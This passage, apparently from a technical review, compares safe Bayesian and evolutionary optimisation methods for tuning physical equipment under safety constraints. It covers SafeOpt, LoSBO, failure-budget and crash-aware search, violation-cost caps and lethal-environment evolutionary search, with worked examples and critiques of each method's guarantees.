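Engineers cannot safely tune β by trial and error here, because some of the trials could be unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues accept that SafeOpt has succeeded on real equipment, but conclude that in practice the method is cautious and does not enforce a hard limit. Their functions are artificial and many machines may behave better, but the guarantee was supposed to keep safety from depending on that kind of luck.

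### Relying on the Lipschitz constant alone

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, takes the safety decision away from the Gaussian process. A setting x is safe if some earlier trial at x′, with reading y, satisfies

y − E − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error. With a reading of 0.9, E = 0.1, L = 2 and h = 0.5, the safe radius is 0.15, compared with 0.2 for an exact reading.

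The proof takes two steps. The true value at x′ is at least y − E, because the error cannot be larger than E. Between x′ and x the function can fall by at most L·d(x′, x), so its value at x is at least h. This argument involves no δ, and every trial is certain to be safe if L and E are right.

LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next. An error in the model may waste trials but does not make the search unsafe, so the experimenter can adjust β freely, even during the run. In the experiments above, LoSBO used β = 2 without a violation and reached the best final performance of the five versions.

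It did so with a slightly cautious value of L and an error limit twice the true one. An experimenter with a real machine needs a source for both values. Fiedler and colleagues suggest getting L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and argue that engineers can at least judge a maximum rate of change, whereas they cannot judge a norm. L can't be estimated from trials on the machine, because those trials would already have to be safe.

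Safety is no longer certain if either value is too low. One faulty sensor reading can also do lasting harm, because LoSBO never removes a setting from the safe set. No useful L exists for equipment that changes abruptly, like the example reactor.

LoSBO also lacks the second part of SafeOpt's guarantee, as Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that it finds the best reachable setting. They suspect it would explore badly on some functions, although they did not come across any.

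#### More than a few controls

Both SafeOpt and LoSBO need a finite list of settings. With 100 positions for each control, two controls give 10,000 combinations, three give a million and ten give 10²⁰. Fiedler and colleagues consider the approach impractical beyond about three controls.

Their second method, LoS-GP-UCB, doesn't need the list. Under the Lipschitz rule, every safe trial has a ball of safe settings around it, so the algorithm can search inside each ball separately and take the best candidate. In tests with one control, it performed slightly worse than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt with a valid β. Fiedler and colleagues also ran it on standard test problems with up to ten controls. Stenger and colleagues mention that a team has used the Lipschitz approach to tune a car's steering controller.

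### Noise with extreme errors

The formulas for β also assume that very large measurement errors are at least as rare as in a normal distribution. Radar, laser rangefinders and network delays can produce them more often, and the size of the errors can depend on the setting.

Tokmak and colleagues addressed this in their 2025 paper by simulating the noise. Before each trial, a computer draws random errors from a model of the sensor and takes the largest as a limit on the real error. For 99.9% confidence that the real error has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the limit, the computer must draw 71 errors for the first trial and 158 for the hundredth. The method then uses these limits to calculate β.

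With ordinary noise, it performed about as well as the standard method. With extreme errors that grew with the setting, it remained safe, while the standard method chose unsafe settings. This second comparison is less telling than it seems, because any method would struggle with noise far larger than its user had stated. The team had given the standard method a noise level of 0.00001, but the typical error at a setting of 0.5 was about 0.1, which is 10,000 times larger.

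Tokmak and colleagues also tuned two controller settings for a simulated robot arm. There were no violations in 200 trials, although the best-performing region was also the closest to the limit. They assumed normally distributed noise, so this test does not show how the method performs under extreme errors on a robot. The method solves a real problem with noise, but it still requires a known norm, which they set to 1 in all their experiments, so it does not answer the main objection of Fiedler and colleagues.

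### Bounds from simulated functions

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) went further and removed the norm in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*. The experimenter specifies how to generate random functions that might resemble the real one. A computer generates many of them, adjusts each to agree with the results so far, and takes the highest and lowest values at each setting as the bounds.

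The number of functions needed can be large. In an example with 1,000 settings, the basic calculation required 21,338 functions to produce bounds with a 90% probability of containing the true function. Only 41 of those functions touched the bounds. A refined calculation that counts the functions touching the bounds needed 674, or 1,877 including earlier attempts, and gave tighter bounds over most of the range.

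The team then tuned a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor-driven arm has to keep balanced upright. The algorithm chose among 10,201 combinations of two controller settings. The safety constraints limited the arm's rotation to 90° from its reference position and the rod's tilt to 45°. In 20 trials the algorithm violated neither constraint, and the final controller let the rod swing much less than the first one did.

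The recipe can include sudden jumps, which a Lipschitz constant cannot describe. Tokmak and colleagues calculated bounds for one function with such jumps but did not run a search on it. The approach is promising for equipment with a hidden jump in its behaviour, provided that the recipe produces jumps like the real one. They have not yet studied what happens when the recipe is wrong.

This is also a weaker kind of guarantee. Its probability is again an average over the functions that the recipe could produce, so it does not cover the worst case for a particular machine, and it applies to each trial separately. At the 90% level used in the experiments, 20 trials could include two unsafe ones on average without contradicting the theory. The pendulum did much better, which suggests that the bounds were more cautious than necessary.

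| Method | What the experimenter must know | Strength of the safety guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with a valid β | Limits on the norm, L and the noise | Probability 1 − δ for the whole run |
| SafeOpt with β = 2 | A suitable model, with no way to check it | None |
| LoSBO | L and the largest error | Certain |
| Simulated noise (2025) | The norm and a model of the noise | High probability, 90% in the experiments |
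| Simulated functions (2026) | A correct recipe and a model of the noise | High probability per trial, 90% in the experiments |

Every method in the table also needs a safe seed.

### When one failure is final

If all the assumptions hold and δ is 5%, on average at most one run in 20 will contain an unsafe trial. Few laboratories will worry about this if an unsafe trial only breaks a cheap part. If it destroys a laboratory's only prototype, worth $1 million, the average loss is up to $50,000 per run, but the laboratory will actually lose either nothing or the whole prototype. Successful runs at other laboratories cannot compensate it for that loss.

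The 95% guarantee also covers only one run. Fourteen runs with the same guarantee, each on a different machine, could have a 51% chance of at least one loss. If the 95% applies to each trial rather than to the whole run, 100 independent trials have only a 0.6% chance of passing without a failure. An experimenter comparing methods therefore has to check whether a paper's guarantee applies to each trial or to the whole run.

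Choosing a smaller δ helps only up to a point. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one of the assumptions is wrong, and that 30% of runs then include a violation, roughly the rate for the worst function with β = 2. With δ = 5%, the overall risk is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%.

Reducing δ to 0.1% lowers the risk to about 3.1%, and no choice of δ can bring it below 3%. Almost all the remaining risk then comes from the assumptions, so checking the threshold, the rate of change and the sensors helps more than reducing δ further. An interlock also helps if it does not depend on the same assumptions.

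## Spending a small number of allowed failures

An experimenter with a few spare test units does not need the near-certainty of safety required when there is only one prototype. SafeOpt can't take advantage of the spares, because it selects the same tests whether the failure budget B is 0 or 10.

In the example of the motor that shakes itself apart at medium speeds, SafeOpt never reaches the best speed, which lies beyond them. An experimenter with a spare motor could jump straight to that speed and lose one motor at worst. Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, ran SafeOpt 100 times on an artificial problem with two controls and several separate safe regions. SafeOpt made no unsafe trials but never left the region where it started.

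Ordinary constrained Bayesian optimisation has the opposite fault. It weights the expected improvement at each setting by the probability that the setting is safe, but ignores how many permitted failures remain. If 30% of its trials fail, a search with B = 10 ends after about 37 trials on average, leaving 63 of a planned 100 unrun.

### Cautious and risky search

Marco and colleagues introduced failures-aware excursion search with the example of the drilling machine. The method adjusts how much risk it takes according to how many failures and trials are left, and it doesn't need a starting point already known to be safe.

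The method first scores every setting. A setting scores high if the objective is likely to cross a certain level there, and to cross it steeply. That level is an estimate of the best value the objective reaches anywhere. This value is unknown during the search, so the algorithm draws many plausible values and averages the resulting scores. Early on, the plausible values lie far from anything measured, which favours unexplored settings. Later they move closer to the best results so far, and the search concentrates around the settings that produced those results.

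A number ρ between 0 and 1 then determines how the algorithm uses the scores:

- If ρ is above 0.5, the search is cautious. The algorithm takes the highest-scoring setting whose probability of meeting every constraint is at least ρ.
- If ρ is 0.5 or less, the search is risky. The algorithm multiplies each score by the probability of safety and takes the highest product, with no minimum probability.

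Suppose one setting has a score of 1 and is 95% likely to be safe, while another has a score of 4 and is 40% likely to be safe. The risky search picks the second, because 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 is more than 1 × 0.95. A cautious search with ρ = 0.7 has to pick the first.

A lower ρ therefore means more risk. One sentence in the paper links a large ρ with greater tolerance of violations, but this contradicts the formulas and the rest of the text. Until the algorithm finds a safe setting, it uses the risky rule regardless of ρ.

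### How failures change ρ

After each trial, a control law moves ρ towards 0.99 if the trial failed and towards 0.01 if it did not. The calculation uses z, the number of standard deviations that corresponds to ρ on a normal curve. For example, z is −1.28 when ρ is 0.1, 0 when ρ is 0.5 and 2.33 when ρ is 0.99. The update is

new z = z + (2.33 − z)·F/b + (−2.33 − z)·b/2n,

where F is 1 after a failure and 0 after a safe trial, b is the number of failures left and n is the number of trials left. The middle term raises ρ after a failure, and does so more strongly when few failures remain. The last term lowers ρ a little after every trial, and it is larger when there are many failures left for the trials that remain.

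Take B = 10, T = 100 and a starting ρ of 0.1, and suppose the first trial fails. There are now 9 failures and 99 trials left, so

new z = −1.28 + 3.61/9 − 1.04 × 9/198 = −1.28 + 0.40 − 0.05 = −0.93,

which corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.18. The next search is still risky. If the first trial had been safe, ρ would have fallen to about 0.09.

A failure raises ρ much more when the budget is almost gone. If ρ is 0.1 and a failure at trial 50 leaves only one more allowed, the middle term is 3.61/1 instead of 3.61/9, and ρ jumps to about 0.99. ρ then falls back below 0.5 after 37 safe trials in a row, so the algorithm can risk its last allowed failure with 13 trials left.

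With most of the budget intact, the law is remarkably tolerant. Applying it to a run that begins with four failures gives:

| Trial | Result | Failures left | ρ afterwards | Next search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 9 | 0.18 | Risky |
| 2 | Failure | 8 | 0.28 | Risky |
| 3 | Failure | 7 | 0.41 | Risky |
| 4 | Failure | 6 | 0.55 | Cautious |
| 5 | Safe | 6 | 0.52 | Cautious |
| 6 | Safe | 6 | 0.49 | Risky |

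This is reasonable if the failures happened by chance, but the control law cannot detect a shared cause, such as a wrong threshold.

The law has two special cases. When no allowed failures are left, it sets ρ to 0.99 for the rest of the run. When more allowed failures than trials are left, it sets ρ to 0.01 because the budget can no longer run out.

The control law does not guarantee that the search stays within its failure budget. If 50 trials remain after the last permitted failure and each carries the full 1% risk that ρ = 0.99 allows, the chance of at least one more failure is about 40%. The law also requires the result of each trial before the next can be set, so it can't adjust in time when several test units run at once.

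### Tests of excursion search

Marco and colleagues compared the method with two constrained methods that do not account for the remaining budget. Constrained expected improvement multiplies the expected gain by the probability of safety, and predictive entropy search picks the trial likely to reveal most about where the best setting is. The main test problems were two standard artificial functions, Hartmann with six controls and Michalewicz with ten. Both had an added constraint that created many separate unsafe regions across the range. Each run had T = 100 and B = 10. A third problem used random functions of three controls with B = 15, for which they gave the methods the correct statistical model.

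The results are averages over 50 runs. Regret is the shortfall of the best safe setting found, so lower is better. The number of safe trials is out of the 100 planned, even if a run ended early.

| Method | Hartmann: regret, safe trials | Michalewicz: regret, safe trials | Three controls: regret, safe trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained expected improvement | 0.33, 68 | 0.75, 15 | 0.71, 21 |
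| Predictive entropy search | 0.14, 61 | 0.74, 16 | 1.32, 14 |
| Failures-aware excursion search | 0.09, 90 | 0.70, 28 | 0.30, 52 |

Excursion search had the lowest average regret and the most safe trials on all three problems. On Hartmann, its lead in regret over predictive entropy search is small and could be due to chance, since results varied a lot between runs, but its gain in safe trials is much clearer.

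On the Michalewicz function, the method only delayed the end of the search. A run with 28 safe trials and a budget of 10 failures can't have lasted much beyond 39 trials, compared with about 26 for constrained expected improvement. With ten controls and many unsafe regions, a budget of 10 was too small to last for 100 trials.

Excursion search differs from its rivals both in how it scores settings and in how it treats the budget, so the comparison also cannot separate the two effects. On the Hartmann function without any constraint, the excursion score alone gave a regret of 0.02, while the best of four standard methods had 0.34. The scoring method may therefore account for much of the lower regret in the constrained tests. Running excursion search with a fixed ρ would show how much the control law adds.

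Another test involved tuning four numbers in the controller of a cart that balances a pole. A trial failed if the cart went past the end of its rail. Over ten repetitions with B = 15 and T = 100, excursion search found a better controller than either of the other two methods. The cart-pole was simulated, so no equipment was at risk. Marco and colleagues say that on a real one, a person would have to reset the rig after an unstable trial.

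They also used the method to shrink a neural network that recognises handwritten digits, with T = 20 and B = 5. Any network over 15 kilobytes counted as a failure. Excursion search again did best over five repetitions, finding a 12.4-kilobyte network with an error rate of 0.76%. However, an oversized network damages nothing, so the size limit was a feasibility constraint with a set number of allowed failures.

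None of these tests involved hardware.

### Learning from a crash

Excursion search updates its models with readings from both safe and failed trials, but a crash returns no reading. Marco, Baumann and colleagues developed a model for crashes and tested it on a real robot.

A successful trial gives a reading of the safety function s, which is at least h, while a crash shows only that s was below h. An ordinary Gaussian process can't use the crash because it needs a number, and a model that records only success or failure discards the readings from successful trials. The crash model uses both the readings and the crashes. It treats every value below h as equally compatible with a crash and uses results at neighbouring settings to infer which values are plausible.

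Suppose the model of the safety constraint starts with a prediction of 0 and an uncertainty of 1 everywhere, and the threshold is 0. Every weight on the drill bit then has a 50% chance of being safe. If the bit breaks at 40,000 lb, the prediction there falls to about −0.8. With a length scale of 10,000 lb, the chance that 30,000 lb is safe falls to about 29%. Nobody has to choose a penalty for the broken bit, and the crash adds no data to the model of the objective.

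The experimenter does not have to know h either, because the algorithm estimates it from the data. The estimate must be below the lowest reading from any successful trial.

#### Artificial problems

Marco and colleagues ran 100 trials on each of three artificial problems and repeated every search 100 times. Half of each range was unsafe. They compared the crash model with three ways of penalising failures and with several constrained methods. The table gives the average share of safe trials.

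| Method | 10 controls | 6 controls | 2 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three penalties | 53% | 65% | 70% |
| Crash model | 78% | 69% | 79% |
| Constrained expected improvement, with h known and readings after failures | 93% | 48% | 75% |
| Success-or-failure model that searches near the start | 86% | 81% | 96% |

The crash model also had lower average regret than all three penalties on every problem. The method in the third row had an unrealistic advantage because it received the true threshold and full readings from failed trials. It found better settings with two and ten controls but worse ones with six. The last method was the safest of the four with two and six controls, but it missed better safe regions further away and had higher regret on those problems.

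The crash model is updated with data from failures, but it does not limit their number. On average, between 21 and 31 of its 100 trials failed, so a budget of 10 failures would typically have ended the search by about halfway. In principle, excursion search could use the crash model's estimate of the probability of safety in place of its own, which would allow a search with a failure budget on equipment that returns no readings after a failure.

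#### A jumping robot

In the hardware test, the aim was to make Solo, a light four-legged robot, jump as high as possible. A higher jump needs more current. If the motors together draw too much, the voltage drops, the control boards shut down all the motors, and the robot lands badly. Only successful jumps gave readings of height and current.

The algorithm tuned four controller settings over 50 jumps. Ten failures occurred in one corner of the range, where the controller reacted most strongly to position errors. From about the 12th jump to the 34th, high jumps and failures were mixed, which suggests the best settings lie close to the limit. The search then moved to safer settings, where the jumps were generally lower.

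The best settings came from the 26th jump. In ten repeat jumps with those settings, the robot averaged 0.784 metres, compared with 0.65 metres for the best hand-tuned jump in an earlier project. Marco and colleagues call this a 34% improvement. That figure fits if height is measured from the robot's resting position of 0.25 metres, whereas the total height rose by about 21%.

The algorithm estimated that the robot fails when the sum of the motors' peak currents exceeds 112.34 amperes. The best jump used about 104.5 amperes. Marco and colleagues suggest using the estimate in later safety mechanisms for the robot. An engineer who does so should leave a margin, because failed jumps gave no current measurements and the exact figure depends on the model's assumptions. A cautious cut-off would be no higher than the largest current at which a jump has succeeded.

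This search shows that a robot can learn from crashes that return no data, though the robot landed badly at least ten times. It could tolerate those landings, and Marco and colleagues intend the method only for failures that are undesirable but not catastrophic. Stenger and colleagues add a practical drawback: such methods need an additional statistical model and, if the problem has no other constraints, a different rule for choosing the next trial.

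### When a person judges the result

Some objectives are hard to measure. For example, a person can usually say which of two drone flips looks better, but not by how much. Preferential Bayesian optimisation builds its model from such comparisons. Its standard form has no special way to record a crash, so it may keep returning to settings that cause crashes.

*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) adds a rule that every crashed trial ranks below every successful one. After each trial, the algorithm adds an artificial comparison between that trial and every earlier trial with the opposite outcome. Five crashes and twelve successes therefore produce 60 comparisons, although the person has made far fewer. These comparisons lower the model's predictions around the crashes and steer the search away from them.

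On artificial problems where about half the range was unsafe, the rule reduced the share of crashed trials from 30% to 11% when each new trial was compared with the best one so far. This is the 63% reduction that Menn and colleagues report. Performance also improved slightly. When each comparison involved two new trials, the standard method crashed in 18% of trials and the new rule in 12%, a drop of a third.

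When SafeOpt, tested with β = 2, had the correct statistical model, it caused few crashes but found settings no better than random search did. On standard test functions, where its model was not exactly right, it crashed slightly more often than the new method. A method designed to allow no failures can therefore crash more often and find worse settings than one that allows a few, when its assumptions are wrong.

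Menn and colleagues then tuned three real machines:

- **A small quadcopter doing backflips.** Three people made 15 trials each, with two or three crashes per person. They preferred different flips, and each search settled on a different result. A trial with a crash took a median of 75 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for one without.
- **A Furuta pendulum.** The controller had to swing the rod upright. Over 20 trials, 4 swing-ups failed with the new rule, 8 with the standard method and 9 with random search. With a small weight added to the rod, the numbers were 6, 8 and 12.
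- **A self-balancing unicycle robot under manual steering.** The user reported 4 crashes in 20 trials of a figure-of-eight course and 3 in 20 trials on a ramp.

The pendulum results are encouraging, but the difference between 10 and 16 failures over 40 trials could easily be due to chance. The quadcopter and unicycle tests were demonstrations without a comparison method.

Menn and colleagues also define a crash broadly, as any unwanted behaviour that leaves the system recoverable, and a user may reject a trial out of strong dislike. All three crashes on the ramp were complaints that the robot turned too slowly. This broad definition makes the tool convenient, but a team with a failure budget would have to keep a separate count of trials that threaten the equipment.

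### Spending a budget of overshoot

When failures are only counted, a compressor that runs one degree too hot counts the same as one that runs twenty degrees too hot. The violation-aware method of Xu and colleagues instead measures the size of violations with a cost function and limits the total to a cap C. Like constrained expected improvement, it chooses a trial by multiplying the expected improvement at each setting by the probability that the setting is safe, but it considers only settings that are very unlikely to use more than the permitted share of the remaining cap.

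If μ is the predicted overshoot at a setting, σ its uncertainty and m the largest overshoot that the remaining cap allows, a setting qualifies when

Φ((m − μ)/σ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability and ε is the accepted chance of exceeding m.

Suppose each violation uses up an amount of the cap equal to the square of the overshoot in degrees, 10 units remain, and one trial may use all of them. The largest overshoot allowed in that trial is then m = √10, or about 3.2 °C. With ε = 1%, a setting with a predicted overshoot of 1 °C qualifies if its uncertainty is 0.9 °C, because the chance of exceeding 3.2 °C is about 0.8%. If the uncertainty is 1.2 °C, that chance is nearly 4% and the algorithm excludes the setting. The algorithm therefore accepts settings that will probably cause a small violation, provided the risk of a large one is low enough.

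Xu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a prototype cooling system, simulated with 12,114 differential equations. The algorithm adjusted the expansion valve and two fan speeds to reduce power consumption, while the gas leaving the compressor was supposed to stay below 331 K (58 °C). They tried caps of 0, 10 and 20. With a cap of 10, the system used about 9% less power after 20 trials than at the best of the initial safe settings. A cap of 20 gave little further benefit.

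Ordinary constrained optimisation improved slightly more slowly than the method with a cap of 10, and exceeded that cap more than tenfold. Most of the excess came after the 12th trial, when it made large changes to the valve while the indoor fan ran slowly. A single overshoot of 10 °C would exceed the cap by that much.

Even with its violation cap set to zero, the violation-aware method found better settings sooner than SafeOpt. Xu and colleagues suggest that SafeOpt uses too many trials to enlarge its safe set, whereas their method enlarges the set only where that is likely to improve the result. The comparison supports allowing small overshoots, but also shows that part of SafeOpt's slowness comes from how it explores rather than from its strict limit.

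#### Changing weather

A setting that is safe on a cool day may overheat the compressor on a hot one. *Violation-Aware Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Controller Performance Optimization with Unmodeled Constraints* (Xu, Jones and colleagues, 2024) extended the method by including outdoor temperature and humidity in the model. The algorithm reads both before each trial. It now compares new settings with the lowest power that the model predicts for the current weather instead of the best result ever measured, because a low power reading from a mild day would be a misleading target in a heatwave.

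The extended method releases the cap gradually. The amount available for one trial is

the smaller of C·S − (cost so far) and C_max,

or zero if the cost so far already exceeds C·S. S is the share of the cap released by that point, which rises to 1 by the last trial, and C_max is the most that any single violation may cost. For example, if C is 20, S has reached 0.4 and earlier violations have cost 3, then 5 units are available. If C_max is 4, the trial may use only 4 of them, an overshoot of 2 °C. A run of safe trials leaves more for later, so the search becomes bolder if it has been too cautious. C_max protects against damage from one large overshoot that the total alone would permit.

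In the case study, Xu and colleagues set ε to 1% for every trial and found that this worked well. At that level, the proof guarantees only a 37% chance of respecting both limits over 100 trials, which take five hours at one trial every three minutes. The much smaller ε needed for a 95% guarantee would rule out many of the settings that make the method faster.

The extended version also ran only in simulation, partly with weather recorded in Zurich. The simulated limit was 333 K (60 °C), and the cost was again the square of the overshoot. A real compressor may not wear in proportion to that cost, so anyone using the method on hardware should first check how much damage overshoots of different sizes do, then choose the cost function and cap to match.

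## Evolutionary search when a failure destroys a test unit

The methods described so far mostly test one setting at a time and use the result to choose the next. A team with thirty identical machines can test thirty settings at once, which suits evolutionary search. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of settings. In each generation it picks parents from the population, usually favouring those with the best results, and makes offspring by mutation, which changes a parent at random, or by crossover, which mixes the settings of two parents. It then tests the offspring and keeps the best settings for the next generation. In its basic form, the algorithm has no model of the machine, so it can't estimate how safe an offspring is before testing it. Kim and colleagues suggest that this and the randomness of the search explain why people have rarely used such algorithms on problems with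 safety constraints.

### A shrinking population

Allmendinger and Knowles (2011), in *Evolutionary Search in Lethal Environments*, imagine a team developing control software for a robotic capsule that patients will swallow for examinations and treatment inside the body. The team first tests a fixed number of prototypes in animals, sending new software to each one by radio. Some software permanently disables its capsule, which the team cannot replace. Each loss reduces the number of programs the team can test in every later generation by one.

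If each trial has a probability p of destroying its capsule, a team that starts with n capsules has on average

n(1 − p)^g

left after g generations. With 30 capsules and 200 generations, the team plans 6,000 trials. At a risk of 0.1% per trial, it completes about 5,440 of them. At 1% it completes about 2,600 and has four capsules left at the end, and at 5% it loses them all after about 600 trials. The failure budget B is 29.

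Allmendinger and Knowles studied this situation entirely in simulation, because real experiments would have been too expensive to repeat often enough for reliable statistics. Each setting consisted of 50 on-off switches. Each run began with 1,000 random settings, and the best 30 became the search's first population. Any setting that scored below the 250th best of the 1,000 was lethal, so about three-quarters of all possible settings would destroy a capsule. Each method had up to 200 generations and ran on the same 100 artificial problems.

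The score was an average of 50 contributions, each depending on one switch and K others. With K = 10, changing one switch alters about 11 contributions on average, and changing two alters about 20. This makes the problem "rugged", meaning that neighbouring settings can have very different scores and many are local peaks, better than all their neighbours but not the best overall. Allmendinger and Knowles also varied how unevenly the switches influenced the score.

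They compared genetic algorithms, which choose parents from the whole population, with a group of independent hill-climbers. Each hill-climber has its own setting, changes one switch at random and keeps the change if the score is at least as good. The table shows average best scores on the most rugged problem they tabulated, in which a few switches had much more influence than the rest. Unless noted otherwise, each method changed one switch at a time, without crossover.

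| Method | Failures harmless | Failures lethal |
|---|---|---|
| Independent hill-climbers | 0.743 | 0.665 |
| Genetic algorithm, parents picked at random | 0.732 | 0.692 |
| Genetic algorithm, each parent the best of four picked at random | 0.728 | 0.707 |
| Same, with crossover half the time | 0.727 | 0.694 |
| Same, changing two switches at a time | 0.729 | 0.677 |
| Genetic algorithm, only the best setting reproduces | 0.721 | 0.710 |
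| Random sampling | 0.652 | 0.632 |

Lethal failures almost reversed the ranking. The hill-climbers fell from first in the table to second-last, ahead of only random sampling, and their lead over it shrank by nearly two-thirds. Among the genetic algorithms, the one that bred only from its single best setting scored lowest when failures were harmless and highest when they were lethal. The pattern was similar but weaker on a smoother problem with K = 4, where the hill-climbers fell from 0.733 to 0.712 and the genetic algorithm with strong selection (the best of four) fell from 0.727 to 0.722.

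### Why variety helps and then hurts

When failures are harmless, a varied population helps keep the search from settling too early. Thirty independent hill-climbing searches can reach many different local optima, one of which may be good. Strong selection soon fills the population with descendants of a few early successes, which can all get stuck at the same mediocre local optimum.

Allmendinger and Knowles argue that variety becomes a drawback when failures are lethal, because it produces offspring that differ greatly from the settings that have survived. On a rugged problem, such offspring are not much safer than random settings. The table supports this explanation, since adding crossover or changing two switches at once made almost no difference when failures were harmless, but both clearly lowered the score when failures were lethal.

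The usual form of mutation has the same weakness. Each of the 50 switches has an independent 1 in 50 chance of changing. Offspring average one change each, but about four in ten of those that change at all have two or more. On the most rugged problems with a few dominant switches, a conventional genetic algorithm with this mutation lasted an average of only about 25 of the 200 generations.

The hill-climbers changed only one switch at a time, as the best genetic algorithms did, so large jumps can't fully explain their poor result. Two other differences probably contributed. A climber with a mediocre setting keeps searching from there, close to the lethal threshold, whereas strong selection moves the genetic algorithm's whole population towards settings further from it. A climber's setting also drops out of the search when its capsule fails. The genetic algorithm loses the capsule too, but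 still carries its best settings over to the next generation.

Allmendinger and Knowles also experimented with an algorithm that learned in advance when to change its selection and mutation rules. One successful policy increased randomness only near the end of the search, and only if a reasonable number of units had survived. This fits the earlier point that the last trials are a good time to take risks if only the best setting found counts.

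### More units or longer tests

A team can divide 6,000 planned trials in different ways, such as 30 capsules for 200 generations or 200 capsules for 30. When failures destroyed capsules, testing many capsules for a few generations gave better results than testing a few for many. Allmendinger and Knowles therefore advise spending more on building units at the start, if possible, and less on prolonging the tests.

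The survival formula helps explain this. At a risk of 1% per trial, 30 capsules complete about 2,600 of the 6,000 planned trials, while 200 capsules complete about 5,200. But the larger fleet also loses about 52 capsules, and the smaller one about 26. The study did not include the price of a capsule, so it does not show how many a team should build. The advice is most convincing for cheap units. For expensive ones, the team would have to work out what each extra unit is worth over the remaining trials. For the algorithm that bred only from its best setting, adding capsules beyond a certain number made no further difference.

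### Rejecting candidates that resemble failures

None of these algorithms screened offspring before testing them. Allmendinger and Knowles suggested adding a filter that blocks settings likely to be lethal, based on the assumption that similar settings give similar results. Work on engines had already produced a filter of this kind.

In *Automotive Engine Calibration with Experiment-Based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, Kaji (2008) proposed running evolutionary search directly on a real engine, so engineers need not choose, build and check a statistical model. In *An online engine control parameter optimization method using a multi-objective genetic algorithm*, Sakawaki and Sakoda of Yamaha Motor describe two searches on a 1.4-litre diesel engine. In the first, the algorithm adjusted seven controls to reduce three pollutants. Limits on emissions and torque variation protected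 the engine and the measuring instruments. If a candidate broke a limit, the computer switched back to a setting known to be acceptable, waited and tried another candidate.

Of the 210 candidates in that search, 85 (40%) broke at least one constraint. In the second search, which tuned the engine's idling, 10 of 110 did. The first search took about 1.7 hours and the second about half an hour, and both found useful settings. A real engine can therefore survive a search with many violations if it is quickly returned to an acceptable setting. If each of those candidates had destroyed an engine, the first search would have destroyed 85.

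Kaji, Ikeda and Kita (2009) introduced a filter called violation avoidance in *Avoidance of constraint violation for experiment-based evolutionary multi-objective optimization*. Before testing a candidate, the algorithm finds the most similar candidate it has already tested. If that one was unsafe, the algorithm discards the new candidate and generates another.

Suppose a drill bit survived 20,000 lb and broke at 40,000 lb. The filter accepts any weight below 30,000 lb because it is closer to the safe trial, even if the true limit is 25,000 lb. The engineer can make the filter more cautious by counting the distance to a safe trial double, which lowers the cutoff to about 26,700 lb. The filter doesn't account for how close the safe trial came to breaking the bit.

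The filter also rejects nothing until the first failure, because a search that starts from safe seeds has only safe trials to compare with, and every candidate's nearest neighbour is therefore safe. With B = 0, the run ends at the first failure, so violation avoidance gives no protection. It can help only a team that can lose at least one unit and continue the search.

Kaji and colleagues reported that the method worked in numerical experiments and on a real diesel engine. In later simulations, Uchida and colleagues added it to CMA-ES, the search algorithm that Kirschner's team had tried on a proton accelerator, and found that it did not greatly reduce the number of unsafe trials. With a more cautious weighting and 20 controls, the search stopped early because it could no longer generate a candidate that passed the filter.

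### Moving candidates into a safe region

Uchida and colleagues proposed a different filter, which moves a doubtful candidate instead of discarding it. CMA-ES draws its candidates from a bell-shaped cloud of settings. After each round, it shifts the cloud towards the best candidates and stretches it in the directions that led to improvement. Their version, safe CMA-ES, surrounds each recent safe trial with a ball of settings that it treats as safe. The Lipschitz test gives the ball's radius, (s(x) − h)/L. If the radius is 0.2 and a candidate lies 0.5 from that trial and outside every other ball, the algorithm moves it straight towards the trial until it is 0.2 away. If there are several balls, it uses the one whose edge is closest to the candidate.

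This resembles the safety rule of LoSBO, but LoSBO needs the experimenter to supply L. Safe CMA-ES estimates L by fitting a Gaussian process to recent results and finding its steepest slope. It increases the estimate when there are few results and also after a violation. For example, if half the candidates in a round are unsafe, it multiplies the estimate by about 3.2, which shrinks the balls by the same factor. The estimate comes down again over later rounds without violations.

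Estimating L means engineers don't have to supply a value they rarely know, but the algorithm can no longer guarantee safety. If the safety function falls more steeply in a region the search has not yet reached, the estimate will be too low and the first candidate there may be unsafe. The algorithm would correct L only after that candidate had failed.

#### Results with 5 and 20 controls

Uchida and colleagues tested the method on four artificial functions, with ten safe seeds and 50 runs for each problem. In one test, half of all settings were unsafe and each run had 1,000 trials. With five controls, more than three-quarters of the runs had no unsafe trial. With 20 controls, unsafe trials occurred in the first few rounds on two functions, probably because the Gaussian process had too little data to estimate L reliably.

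In another test, the best setting lay exactly on the safety limit. The median run of safe CMA-ES had no unsafe trials, while the other methods kept accumulating violations. The extra safety slowed the search, which needed almost twice as many trials on one function with 20 controls.

These results are good for a team with spare robots, but they leave a considerable risk for a team with only one, because a median of zero is compatible with failures in almost half the runs. The number of trials is also an obstacle, since the second test allowed 50,000 trials with five controls, which would take about five weeks of continuous work at one minute per trial.

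#### On-off settings

Some problems involve yes-or-no choices rather than continuous settings, such as which drugs to combine while limiting toxicity. *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026) adapts the approach to these problems in an algorithm called safe ASNG. The algorithm keeps a probability of "yes" for each choice, draws two candidates per round and adjusts the probabilities towards the better one.

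The distance between two settings is now the number of switches that differ, and L is the largest change in safety that one switch can cause. If a safe trial has a margin of 6 and L is 2, settings that differ from it in up to three switches count as safe. If a candidate differs in five, the algorithm changes two of them back, choosing the two that make the resulting candidate most probable under the algorithm's current probabilities.

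An estimate of L that is too high causes more trouble here than with dials. If L is larger than the margin of every safe trial, the safe region contains only settings that the algorithm has already tried, and the search stops. Safe ASNG therefore lowers its estimate until at least one trial has neighbours that count as safe. This keeps the search going by overriding the algorithm's own safety estimate, so an experimenter with a single prototype might prefer the search to stop.

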